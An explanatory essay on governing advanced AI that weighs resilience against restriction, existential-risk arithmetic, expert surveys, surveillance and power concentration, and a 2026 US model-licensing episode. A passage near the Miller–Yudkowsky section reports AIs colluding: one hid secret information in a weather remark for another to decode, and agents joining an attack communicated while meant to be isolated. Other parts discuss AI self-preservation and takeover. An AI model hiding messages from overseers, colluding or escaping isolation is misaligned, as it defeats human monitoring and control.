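It is unclear how close that point is. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that expert reviewers rejected the papers leading AI agents wrote when asked to do open-ended research. The essay argues that AI is much better at tasks where success is easy to check, which would explain why it can prove theorems and still write poor papers. AI research includes both kinds of work. A computer can measure whether a new training method improves a model, but it is harder to judge which question to study next. AI could therefore improve itself a great deal before it has good research taste.

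### Resilience instead of restriction

Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, to rules that keep powerful AI in few hands. They argue that the knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread and that openly available models are only months behind the best ones. A restriction also creates a single point of failure. If a thief steals the weights of a restricted model and nobody has prepared other defences, the restriction has achieved little.

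Resilience would mean testing the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids, paying experts to report security holes, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Defenders have adapted to powerful tools before. Programs that automatically find software faults have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them, yet they became standard defensive tools. In the internet's early years, however, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

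The two authors call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on predicted harm, restricts people not directly responsible for it, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Such measures have a poor record in computing. For example, the United States once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. It later dropped most of those controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

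By this standard, an American law on pacing would be less extraordinary than it sounds. It would act on predicted harm, but Congress would pass it in the normal way. If a laboratory lost control of its own agents, the company restricted by the law would also be the one responsible. A ban on publishing model weights would be more extraordinary, because it would restrict a developer for what a criminal might do in the future.

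Restriction and resilience also work well together. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that restrictions can delay the spread of an ability by a few months at most, and conclude that resilience is more urgent. But a few months can be a useful head start for defenders, as in the case of Linux, and they accept that testing models before release could provide one. They also admit that governments have neglected resilience because it requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. A government that can't manage the pace of AI development might also be unable to protect every hospital.

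Some resilience measures would do harm if the authors are wrong about superintelligence. For example, they recommend competition and the open release of models, while admitting that these might make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course. That works for competition policy, but nobody can reverse the release of a very capable model, so it is a poor choice by Collingridge's standard.

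### Present harms and future ones

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) replied that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. It argued that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, they should have been shutting down their data centres. If they thought the danger was further off, the paper argued, other risks should come first, because AI was already causing concentrated harm and would worsen inequality, and a malicious person using AI could do great damage long before AI could do so by itself.

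Lazar and colleagues want institutions that reduce existing risks and can respond to new ones, and they endorse precautions against dangers that haven't yet appeared. They also ask why anyone would trust a society to manage future AI if it won't deal with the AI it has. Bengio replies that nobody tells campaigners to stop discussing climate change because it distracts from child labour. He thinks people concerned about AI's current harms and people concerned about its future risks both want public oversight, and should unite against companies that don't. Attention and money are limited, but an outside audit could check a model for both bias and dangerous abilities.

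The argument about urgency is also dated. In 2023 the danger seemed to depend on an unpredictable scientific advance, but by 2026 Amodei was worried about what a swarm of agents could do within a year. The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, still argues that "We have no idea how to create such machines" and that enlarging language models won't be nearly enough. He may be right that superintelligence needs new ideas, but a swarm would not have to be superintelligent to do serious damage. Bengio also recalls that most AI researchers, himself included, had expected abilities like ChatGPT's to take decades. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, warns against dismissing people who expect superintelligence soon, since many are well informed and some have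 impressive forecasting records.

### Arithmetic and the burden of proof

Another philosopher, David Thorstad, objects to the arithmetic that ranks existential risk above everything else. Bostrom's 2013 calculation multiplied a tiny reduction in risk by 10¹⁶ future lives, as if all those people would live once humanity escaped the present danger, but later centuries will have dangers too. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), Thorstad shows how much these later dangers change the result.

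Suppose each century of human life is worth v and carries the same risk of extinction, r. If humanity survives this century, its expected future, including this century, is worth v/r. A policy that removes a fraction f of this century's risk lowers the chance of extinction by f × r, so its value is

f × r × v/r = f × v

Even a policy that removed all of this century's risk would be worth only one century of life, whatever the size of that risk. If each century has a billion people and a 20% risk, the expected future is five billion lives. Bostrom's risk reduction of 10⁻⁸ would then save 50 lives rather than 100 million.

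People who expect a vast future can reply that the risk won't stay constant. If humanity is in an unusually dangerous period, and safe superintelligence or settlements in space would end it, surviving this century is worth far more. Thorstad doubts that there is good evidence for such a sharp and lasting fall in risk. His argument seriously weakens the claim that tiny reductions in risk outweigh any present good.

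This objection is much weaker against the case for governing AI, which doesn't depend on 10¹⁶ lives being at stake. If a policy lowered the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save an expected eight million of the eight billion people alive today. The difficult part is showing that a policy would achieve that reduction. Bengio makes a similar reply to people who compare AI risk to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward justifies acting on any chance at all. He writes that a 5% chance isn't tiny and that losses can be unacceptable without being infinite.

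The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the larger a possible harm, the less likely it has to be before people take it seriously. Suppose a precaution would do as much harm as 1,000 deaths and remove a tenth of the risk of extinction. If we count only the 8 billion people alive today, the precaution is worth taking if that risk exceeds 1,000 ÷ (0.1 × 8 billion), or about one in 800,000. Anyone who ignores the danger therefore has to be extremely sure that it won't happen, and Price thinks few of those who dismiss it have asked how likely they are to be wrong.

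His main example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster rockets, warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. NASA officials reacted with disdain, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and seven people died. NASA's managers had put the risk of catastrophic failure at one in 100,000, while its engineers put it at about one in 100.

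Price acknowledges that the Challenger engineers understood a particular part, whereas nobody understands future AI that well. The example also comes from a biased sample, because people remember the warnings that came true. The principle applies to the dangers of governance too, so a small chance that a pause leads to permanent stagnation also deserves serious attention. Price's argument shows that people should investigate the risk and take precautions that require little sacrifice, but it doesn't show that they should accept a precaution that requires a large one.

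### What AI researchers believe

Any such calculation needs a probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound way to estimate one for AI catastrophe. Insurers can count past car accidents and poker players can calculate odds from the rules, but forecasters of AI risk have neither similar past events nor a precise model. Their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Bengio agrees that no quantitative model exists but partly trusts experts' combined judgement, much as people trust economists' long-term forecasts. Three surveys have asked AI researchers about the danger, each in a different way.

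| Survey | What it asked | Replies | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | The probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power | 2,778 of about 20,000 people invited | Half answered 5% or more |
| University College London | "What worries you most about AI?" | 3,718 answers, from a survey covering over 90 countries | Malicious use 10.6%, misinformation 8.8%, jobs 7.1%, alignment and control 4.0%, existential risk 3.4% |
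| Field, 2025 | Agreement with nine statements | 111, about 10% of those invited | 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks; 43% called such risks overstated |

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected criticisms of the AI Impacts survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part because he thought many questions came from the perspective of people who expect doom. For some questions, respondents had to assume that somebody would eventually build a machine better than people at every task. A respondent who thought there was only an even chance of that would have to halve their answer to get their overall estimate. Another researcher took part and regretted it because the survey didn't specify how extinction would happen. Critics also noted that AI Impacts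 had received money from funders associated with effective altruism.

Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that she had written one of the best summaries of the arguments against expecting extinction. Her team had also invited people from more conferences than before. But about 86% of those invited didn't answer, which remains a problem. If all of them would have put the risk at 0%, only about 7% of everyone invited would have put it at 5% or more. The true share is probably much higher, but the survey can't show how much higher.

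Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, presents the University College London results as a correction to talk of extinction. The team coded the answers by hand, and one answer could count under several headings. Existential risk didn't reach the top ten. This is good evidence of what is on researchers' minds, but it doesn't contradict the 5% figure, because the question didn't cover how likely or how bad anything was. A person can think that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here.

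Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, finds that researchers' beliefs form two clusters, one that sees future AI as a tool people can switch off and another that sees it as an agent that may resist. Many respondents knew little about the theory behind the second view, and 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated.

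There is only weak evidence for Field's suggestion that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. The correlation of −0.23 means that familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief, and people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. Reading a short passage about AI safety also barely changed respondents' opinions, which is surprising if they were sceptical mainly because nobody had explained the arguments to them.

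The answers about timing are more useful for governance. In Field's survey, 42% of respondents said people should build AI better at science than the best human scientists "eventually, but not soon", 23% said as fast as possible, and 7% said never. Caution about speed therefore seems fairly common even among researchers who disagree about catastrophe, though the sample was small and about a tenth were safety researchers. All three surveys predate the rapid progress of 2026.

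### Acting without a forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that governments should prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the main assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. By this standard, AI policies differ greatly in how much a government has to know before adopting them.

| Policy | What has to be true for it to be a good idea |
|---|---|
| Incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, stronger defences for hospitals and power grids | Some accidents or attacks will happen |
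| Outside tests and embedded evaluators | Developers sometimes miss or hide dangers |
| Research on verifying an international agreement | Governments may one day want an agreement |
| A wait before a new model helps to build its successor | Self-improvement could outrun human supervision |
| Open release of ever more capable models | Defenders will keep gaining at least as much as attackers |
| A pause lasting many years | The danger is high, and safety research will make good use of the time |
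| No limits at all | The danger is very low, or governance can't reduce it |

Reporting rules and stronger defences make sense whether someone thinks superintelligence is a fantasy or expects it next year. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) warns against "the false comfort of prediction", and these measures require almost no prediction. A ban until 2040 and a decision to do nothing both rely heavily on prediction, although supporters of doing nothing seldom have to defend their forecast.

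A required wait of 60 to 90 days between models is an intermediate measure. If self-improvement proves harmless, customers will have waited a few extra months for new models, and the government can drop the rule. If it proves dangerous, the rule will be too weak by itself, but inspectors and companies will already have practice in applying a limit that Congress could extend.

A government can also decide in advance what evidence would make it tighten or relax its rules. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes five tests of whether AI still behaves like earlier technologies. They check whether simple trends still predict its performance, whether people still supervise its improvement, and whether audits reliably reduce harm. They also check whether computing power, energy and data still limit progress, and whether schools, labour markets and the law adapt within years.

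The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Jobs and growth looked ordinary, and OpenAI said in September that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening. But Amodei reported a drastic acceleration, and OpenAI's evaluation led to the attack it should have prevented. Makrehchi would use ordinary regulation for most AI and keep stricter measures, such as staged release and international coordination, for extreme cases. To apply the tests, governments would need information that only the laboratories now have, including the share of their research that AI does without supervision.

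## The objection that planned control concentrates power

To find out whether AI is improving itself without supervision, and to stop it if necessary, a government would need the power to inspect laboratories and halt their work. A worldwide ban would require those powers in every country. Critics object that an authority strong enough to stop dangerous AI everywhere could also suppress dissent worldwide. Inspectors searching private computers for secret AI projects could also look for banned books. If the authority turned against the people it was meant to protect, they might have nowhere to escape to and no way to remove it.

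### How much control safety might require

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) suggests that technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become much better at controlling individuals and one another. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of more than half of economic output for over a decade.

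In one of Bostrom's examples, anybody can make a nuclear explosive from glass, metal and batteries. He considers it plausible that more than one person in a million, or at least 8,000 people today, would cause mass destruction even if the police were certain to catch them. Governments could not take glass and batteries away from everyone, so the police would have to stop each of these people before they acted. Some states might refuse to watch their citizens closely enough, so the world would also need a form of global governance that could compel those states to do it.

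Bostrom imagines an extreme version called the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI monitors the recordings, and officers can send a drone or a police unit if something looks suspicious. At $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of the world's economic output.

Even very accurate surveillance would flag many innocent people. If the AI identified nearly all of the 8,000 plotters and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of everyone else, it would flag about eight million innocent people, or about 1,000 for each plotter. Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

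He does not recommend building the Panopticon. He argues that the hypothesis is one reason to strengthen policing and global governance, but offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of reasons for and against. His more practical suggestions include tracking dangerous biological materials and running background checks on workers in certain laboratories.

Bostrom warns against waiting for a clear danger, because a surveillance system takes years to build and a new weapon could spread within days. A country could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it would be risky even if nobody intended to switch it on. But he thinks building a system carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic.

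Unlike a home-made bomb, advanced AI still needs large data centres, so inspectors could monitor those without monitoring everyone. The danger to liberty therefore depends on how long dangerous AI remains expensive enough to require such centres.

### Whether a long pause needs a police state

In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares defend a ban on superintelligence. They point out that governments already ban technologies such as chemical weapons, and argue that one more ban would not bring totalitarianism, just as nuclear treaties did not. Because AI is expensive and needs specialised chips, they say, officials could control the chips and leave most people's lives alone. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a laptop might be enough to build superintelligence in ten years if people keep improving chips and algorithms,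 so they want to stop that research too.

Opponents of an indefinite pause argued in 2023 that this control would be very hard to maintain. The price of computation has halved every two or three years since 1945, so even if a ban made chips eleven times as expensive, further progress could cancel the increase in about a decade. Small groups can also find better algorithms. A country that broke the ban might become enormously rich, and governments have failed to stop other countries from becoming tax havens even though the reward for that is much smaller. They concluded that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state.

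Both arguments could be right, because they concern different lengths of time. A pause of a few years could rely mainly on inspecting data centres. A much longer one would have to restrict what researchers study and publish, and perhaps eventually what people run on their computers at home. Restrictions on research come closest to censorship. American courts let the government block publication in advance only in narrow circumstances, but researchers in authoritarian countries have no such protection.

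One reply in the 2023 debate was that people would end a pause before they accepted a police state. That seems likely in a democracy, at least while voters still have a choice. But a pause can outlast its original purpose. Germany's moratorium on nuclear energy after the Fukushima accident in 2011 was supposed to last three months but became part of a complete phase-out.

### Why a global tyranny might last

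In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considers how a totalitarian government could become permanent. He argues that the main threat to such regimes came from doubters inside the ruling party. When a committed leader died, the successor might already have lost faith, partly because freer countries were visibly richer and less brutal. A regime could cut itself off from those countries, but it would then fall behind them economically and militarily. A world government would have no freer neighbours to raise doubts among its officials or overtake it, so it could survive even if it stagnated.

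New technology could also solve a regime's problem of succession. The regime might use brain scans to keep doubters out of the party, or extend its leader's life. Caplan thinks Stalin and Mao could still be in power if medicine had kept them in peak condition. This possibility is awkward for transhumanists, but he calls it "madness" to make everyone die of old age to avoid a small risk of tyranny. He would let individuals use these technologies freely and closely watch how governments use them.

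Caplan also worries that exaggerated fears of catastrophe could lead people to create a world government that then becomes totalitarian. After the Second World War, Bertrand Russell, a philosopher famous for his pacifism, argued for threatening Moscow with a nuclear attack unless it accepted a world government, though he later changed his mind. Caplan concedes that a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were really doomed without decisive action.

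Caplan guesses that a totalitarian world government has a 5% chance of emerging in the next 1,000 years and lasting at least another 1,000. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25% if only one country remains. On these figures, a policy that made a single world government one percentage point more likely would add at most about a quarter of a percentage point to the risk of lasting tyranny. Even if tyranny were as bad as extinction, the policy would be worth that risk if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than that. Caplan says on his blog, Bet On It, that he has never lost sleep over the danger, and he admits that his numbers involve guesswork.

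An AI treaty would not reduce the number of countries, but Caplan worries that an agency with a narrow purpose could gradually take on other purposes, as the European Economic Community did when it grew into the European Union. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that people could not escape a world government's bad policies by moving abroad. Under a treaty limited to AI, they could still move to a country with a freer press or lower taxes, though not to one that permitted superintelligence.

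*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Bostrom's surveillance state would probably increase the danger. To stay in power, the state would want weapons nobody else had. It would also need an AI that watched everyone and could summon armed police, which could be one of the most dangerous systems ever built. A government with the power to solve a problem also won't necessarily use it well. Many governments subsidise fossil fuels, for example, despite the harm these fuels do.

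The essay favours having many people develop technology quickly, so that defences arrive sooner. If a weapon is ten years away and the defence against it is 20 years away, doubling the speed of all research would shrink the dangerous gap between them from ten years to five. But faster research doesn't speed up every part of a defence. A vaccine still needs clinical trials, and a legislature still needs time to pass a law.

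A commenter objected that the essay misrepresents Bostrom, who discusses the drawbacks of surveillance himself. The essay accepts that moderately more policing of risky technologies could do some good, so its argument is much stronger against a global surveillance state than against audits of AI companies.

### Miller and Yudkowsky on a ban

Caplan worries about human rulers, but an AI could also become a singleton. The computer scientist Mark Miller and Yudkowsky debated this danger in 2025. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks*, they want similar things in the long term but recommend opposite strategies. Yudkowsky wants an international treaty that stops anyone from building superintelligence. Miller considers a singleton the greatest danger and argues that such a treaty would make one more likely.

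A ban could concentrate power in at least two ways. The authority enforcing it might become a singleton, a single power with no effective rival, or a secret project might succeed after all its law-abiding rivals had stopped, leaving no other advanced AI to resist it.

Miller would spread power among many AIs and human institutions. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter from a book he co-wrote, compares this with the US Constitution. The framers set institutions against one another because they cared more about preventing tyranny than about efficient government. Similarly, no AI would need perfect values if many others could restrain it.

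The chapter also describes evidence that AIs might cooperate against people. In one study, researchers gave an AI negative inside information about Microsoft and told it to keep the information secret. The AI hid a warning in a remark about the weather, and a second AI decoded it. The hundreds of OpenAI agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face had also communicated when they were supposed to be isolated. Human checks and balances work partly because people are bad at hiding their motives, and AIs might be much better at hiding theirs.

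The chapter also warns that if a country believes a rival's AI will soon be able to take over the world, it has a reason to attack first, even if the belief is false. This is a good argument against a secret race to superintelligence. It may even support Yudkowsky's treaty, since reliable inspections could reassure each country that the others weren't about to win.

Yudkowsky and Soares would ban both governments and companies from building superintelligence. But the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, and an AI treaty with a similar exemption would protect the lead of the countries already ahead. Even without an exemption, the strongest countries would probably do most of the enforcement. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that a ban would need strict enforcement, and a superpower could use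 a false accusation of cheating as an excuse to attack an enemy.

### The United States in 2026

The American government has already controlled the release of AI models, though the Trump administration took office promising not to interfere with the industry. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine the most capable models early. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) explains that the government would get access up to 30 days before release, and that the order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

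On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. Anthropic restored the models 19 days later, on 1 July.

Some people wondered whether the government was singling out Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its models without restriction for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Al Habtoor Research Centre says the Pentagon then labelled it a supply chain risk, which effectively barred defence contractors from using its technology. But the government had a plausible safety concern, because an earlier Anthropic model had been extraordinarily good at finding security holes.

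OpenAI's experience later that month suggests that the policy extended beyond the government's dispute with Anthropic. Under pressure from the administration, OpenAI at first released GPT-5.6 only to organisations that the government had vetted. It said this kind of access process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, saw the decision as a sign that the treatment of Anthropic was becoming a policy for the whole industry.

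The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The Information reported in November that officials were still refusing to release information about it. Secrecy makes favouritism hard to detect. If one company gets approval in a week and another waits a month, outsiders can't tell whether the second company's model was more dangerous or officials favoured the first company.

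The James Madison Institute warns that a government can use control over releases to demand concessions from AI companies, because a company earns nothing from a model it can't sell. Officials might begin by asking a company for evidence that its model won't help hackers, and later ask the company to make the model's answers about the president more flattering. The institute notes that the Chinese government already decides which AI products its citizens may use and what those products may say.

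These events strongly support the fear that officials will use AI controls arbitrarily. They also weaken the case for avoiding that danger by having no AI law. Just Security argues that courts would immediately block a compulsory permit system with no basis in existing law. But the government could use export controls against Anthropic without a new law and pressure OpenAI without a formal permit system. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "arbitrary" and reports Anthropic's view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but not in this way.

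### Whether leading companies write the rules

A government can also concentrate power by protecting the companies it is supposed to regulate, which economists call regulatory capture. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, made this charge against the legislation Amodei proposed in November, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* gives one of Sacks's reasons for this objection. A proposed safety rule would apply to models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, about a hundredth of what the leading models use. If a leading training run costs $1 billion, a run at the threshold would cost about $10 million at the same price per calculation. Many smaller developers could afford that run but might struggle to pay for the required audits, while Anthropic could pay for them easily.

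Raising the threshold to 10²⁷ calculations would spare those developers, at least for now. But the estimates in Barnett's paper imply that better algorithms could cut the calculations needed for the same abilities from 10²⁷ to 10²⁵ in roughly one to four years. A high threshold would then miss dangerous models. The government could instead keep a lower threshold and pay for small developers' tests.

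Karpf shares some of Sacks's suspicion and notes that Anthropic has boasted of a potential market worth $30 trillion. He still wants regulation because he thinks it can change what companies find profitable. A law that helps Anthropic could also make the public safer, as Bueno de Mesquita's argument about common limits suggests.

Sacks prefers product liability, under which companies pay for harm their products cause, to official approval. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks told the two companies to slow down without asking for anything in return. Liability gives officials less power over releases, but like More's similar proposal, it would do little to deter a catastrophe that no company could pay for.

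### Power without planning

Unplanned development could also leave one company or state in control. The winner of a race to superintelligence might gain military and economic power that nobody else could match. Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026) raises the possibility that power would be concentrated to an unprecedented degree in whoever controlled such a system. If a company won, voters would have had no say in choosing its chief executive, and it might become too powerful for courts to restrain.

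AI could remove some checks on power well before it reached superintelligence. *Liberty by Design* points out that most soldiers would refuse to fire on civilians, which makes it harder for a commander to seize power. A commander with an army of obedient machines would not face that obstacle. Companies and governments also depend on workers who can leave. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" probably had some influence because their laboratories still needed them, and they would have less if AI did their jobs.

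Caplan doubted that a breakthrough in AI would let one country dominate the world, because he expected others to learn about it too quickly. The short leads between today's laboratories support his view. His argument would be weaker if AI began to improve itself rapidly, since a lead of a few months might then be enough for one country to dominate. Some researchers who have drafted a treaty against superintelligence accept that their plan creates some risk of authoritarianism, but they think the present course is riskier. Nobody has good evidence for comparing the two risks. Which is greater depends partly on what prevents the people enforcing a treaty from abusing their power.

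### Safeguards on the people in charge

Four common safeguards protect people against different kinds of abuse.

| Safeguard | What it helps to prevent | Its main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules | Secret standards and favours for friendly companies | The rules themselves may be bad |
| Courts | Punishment of critics and decisions outside the law | Judges may act too slowly |
| Time limits | Emergency powers that continue because nobody ends them | Frightened legislators can keep renewing them |
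| Separate inspectors | One office collecting the evidence, judging it and choosing the punishment | A leader who appoints all the inspectors can influence them |

Published rules would have helped most in June. The government could have published which capabilities justify blocking a model while keeping the details of a security hole secret. Anthropic could then have argued that its models didn't meet the standard for blocking, and outsiders could have checked whether OpenAI received the same treatment.

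Courts would have needed to act unusually fast to help during a 19-day ban. A law could require officials to show a judge their evidence within a few days or else let the company release its model. Allowing a release just because the court was busy would be dangerous, so the law should give such cases priority.

Time limits help prevent a pause from lasting longer than anyone intended. A pause that ends automatically after a year continues only if its supporters persuade the legislature to renew it, whereas a pause without a time limit continues until the legislature repeals it, which a divided legislature may fail to do. But a pause could also expire just as AI was becoming more dangerous, so legislators should vote on renewal well before the deadline.

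Separate inspectors can limit what a government learns as well as what it decides. Bostrom suggests a surveillance system that works only with permission from several independent groups and shows each official only the information they need. In the Foresight Institute chapter, Miller and his co-authors propose a similar system for AI. A developer would test a model on its own computers and send evaluators only the results, which would protect trade secrets and private data from a government that wanted to misuse them. However, the encryption methods involved are still too expensive for large-scale use, and evaluators would need a way to confirm that the developer had tested the right model.

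None of these safeguards would reliably restrain a world government that controlled its own courts and inspectors. A treaty among independent countries is safer in this respect, especially if they can leave it, but the right to leave also weakens the treaty. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and tested a bomb three years later. An AI treaty could require a long notice period, with inspections continuing throughout, to give other countries time to respond before a departing member restarted its programme.
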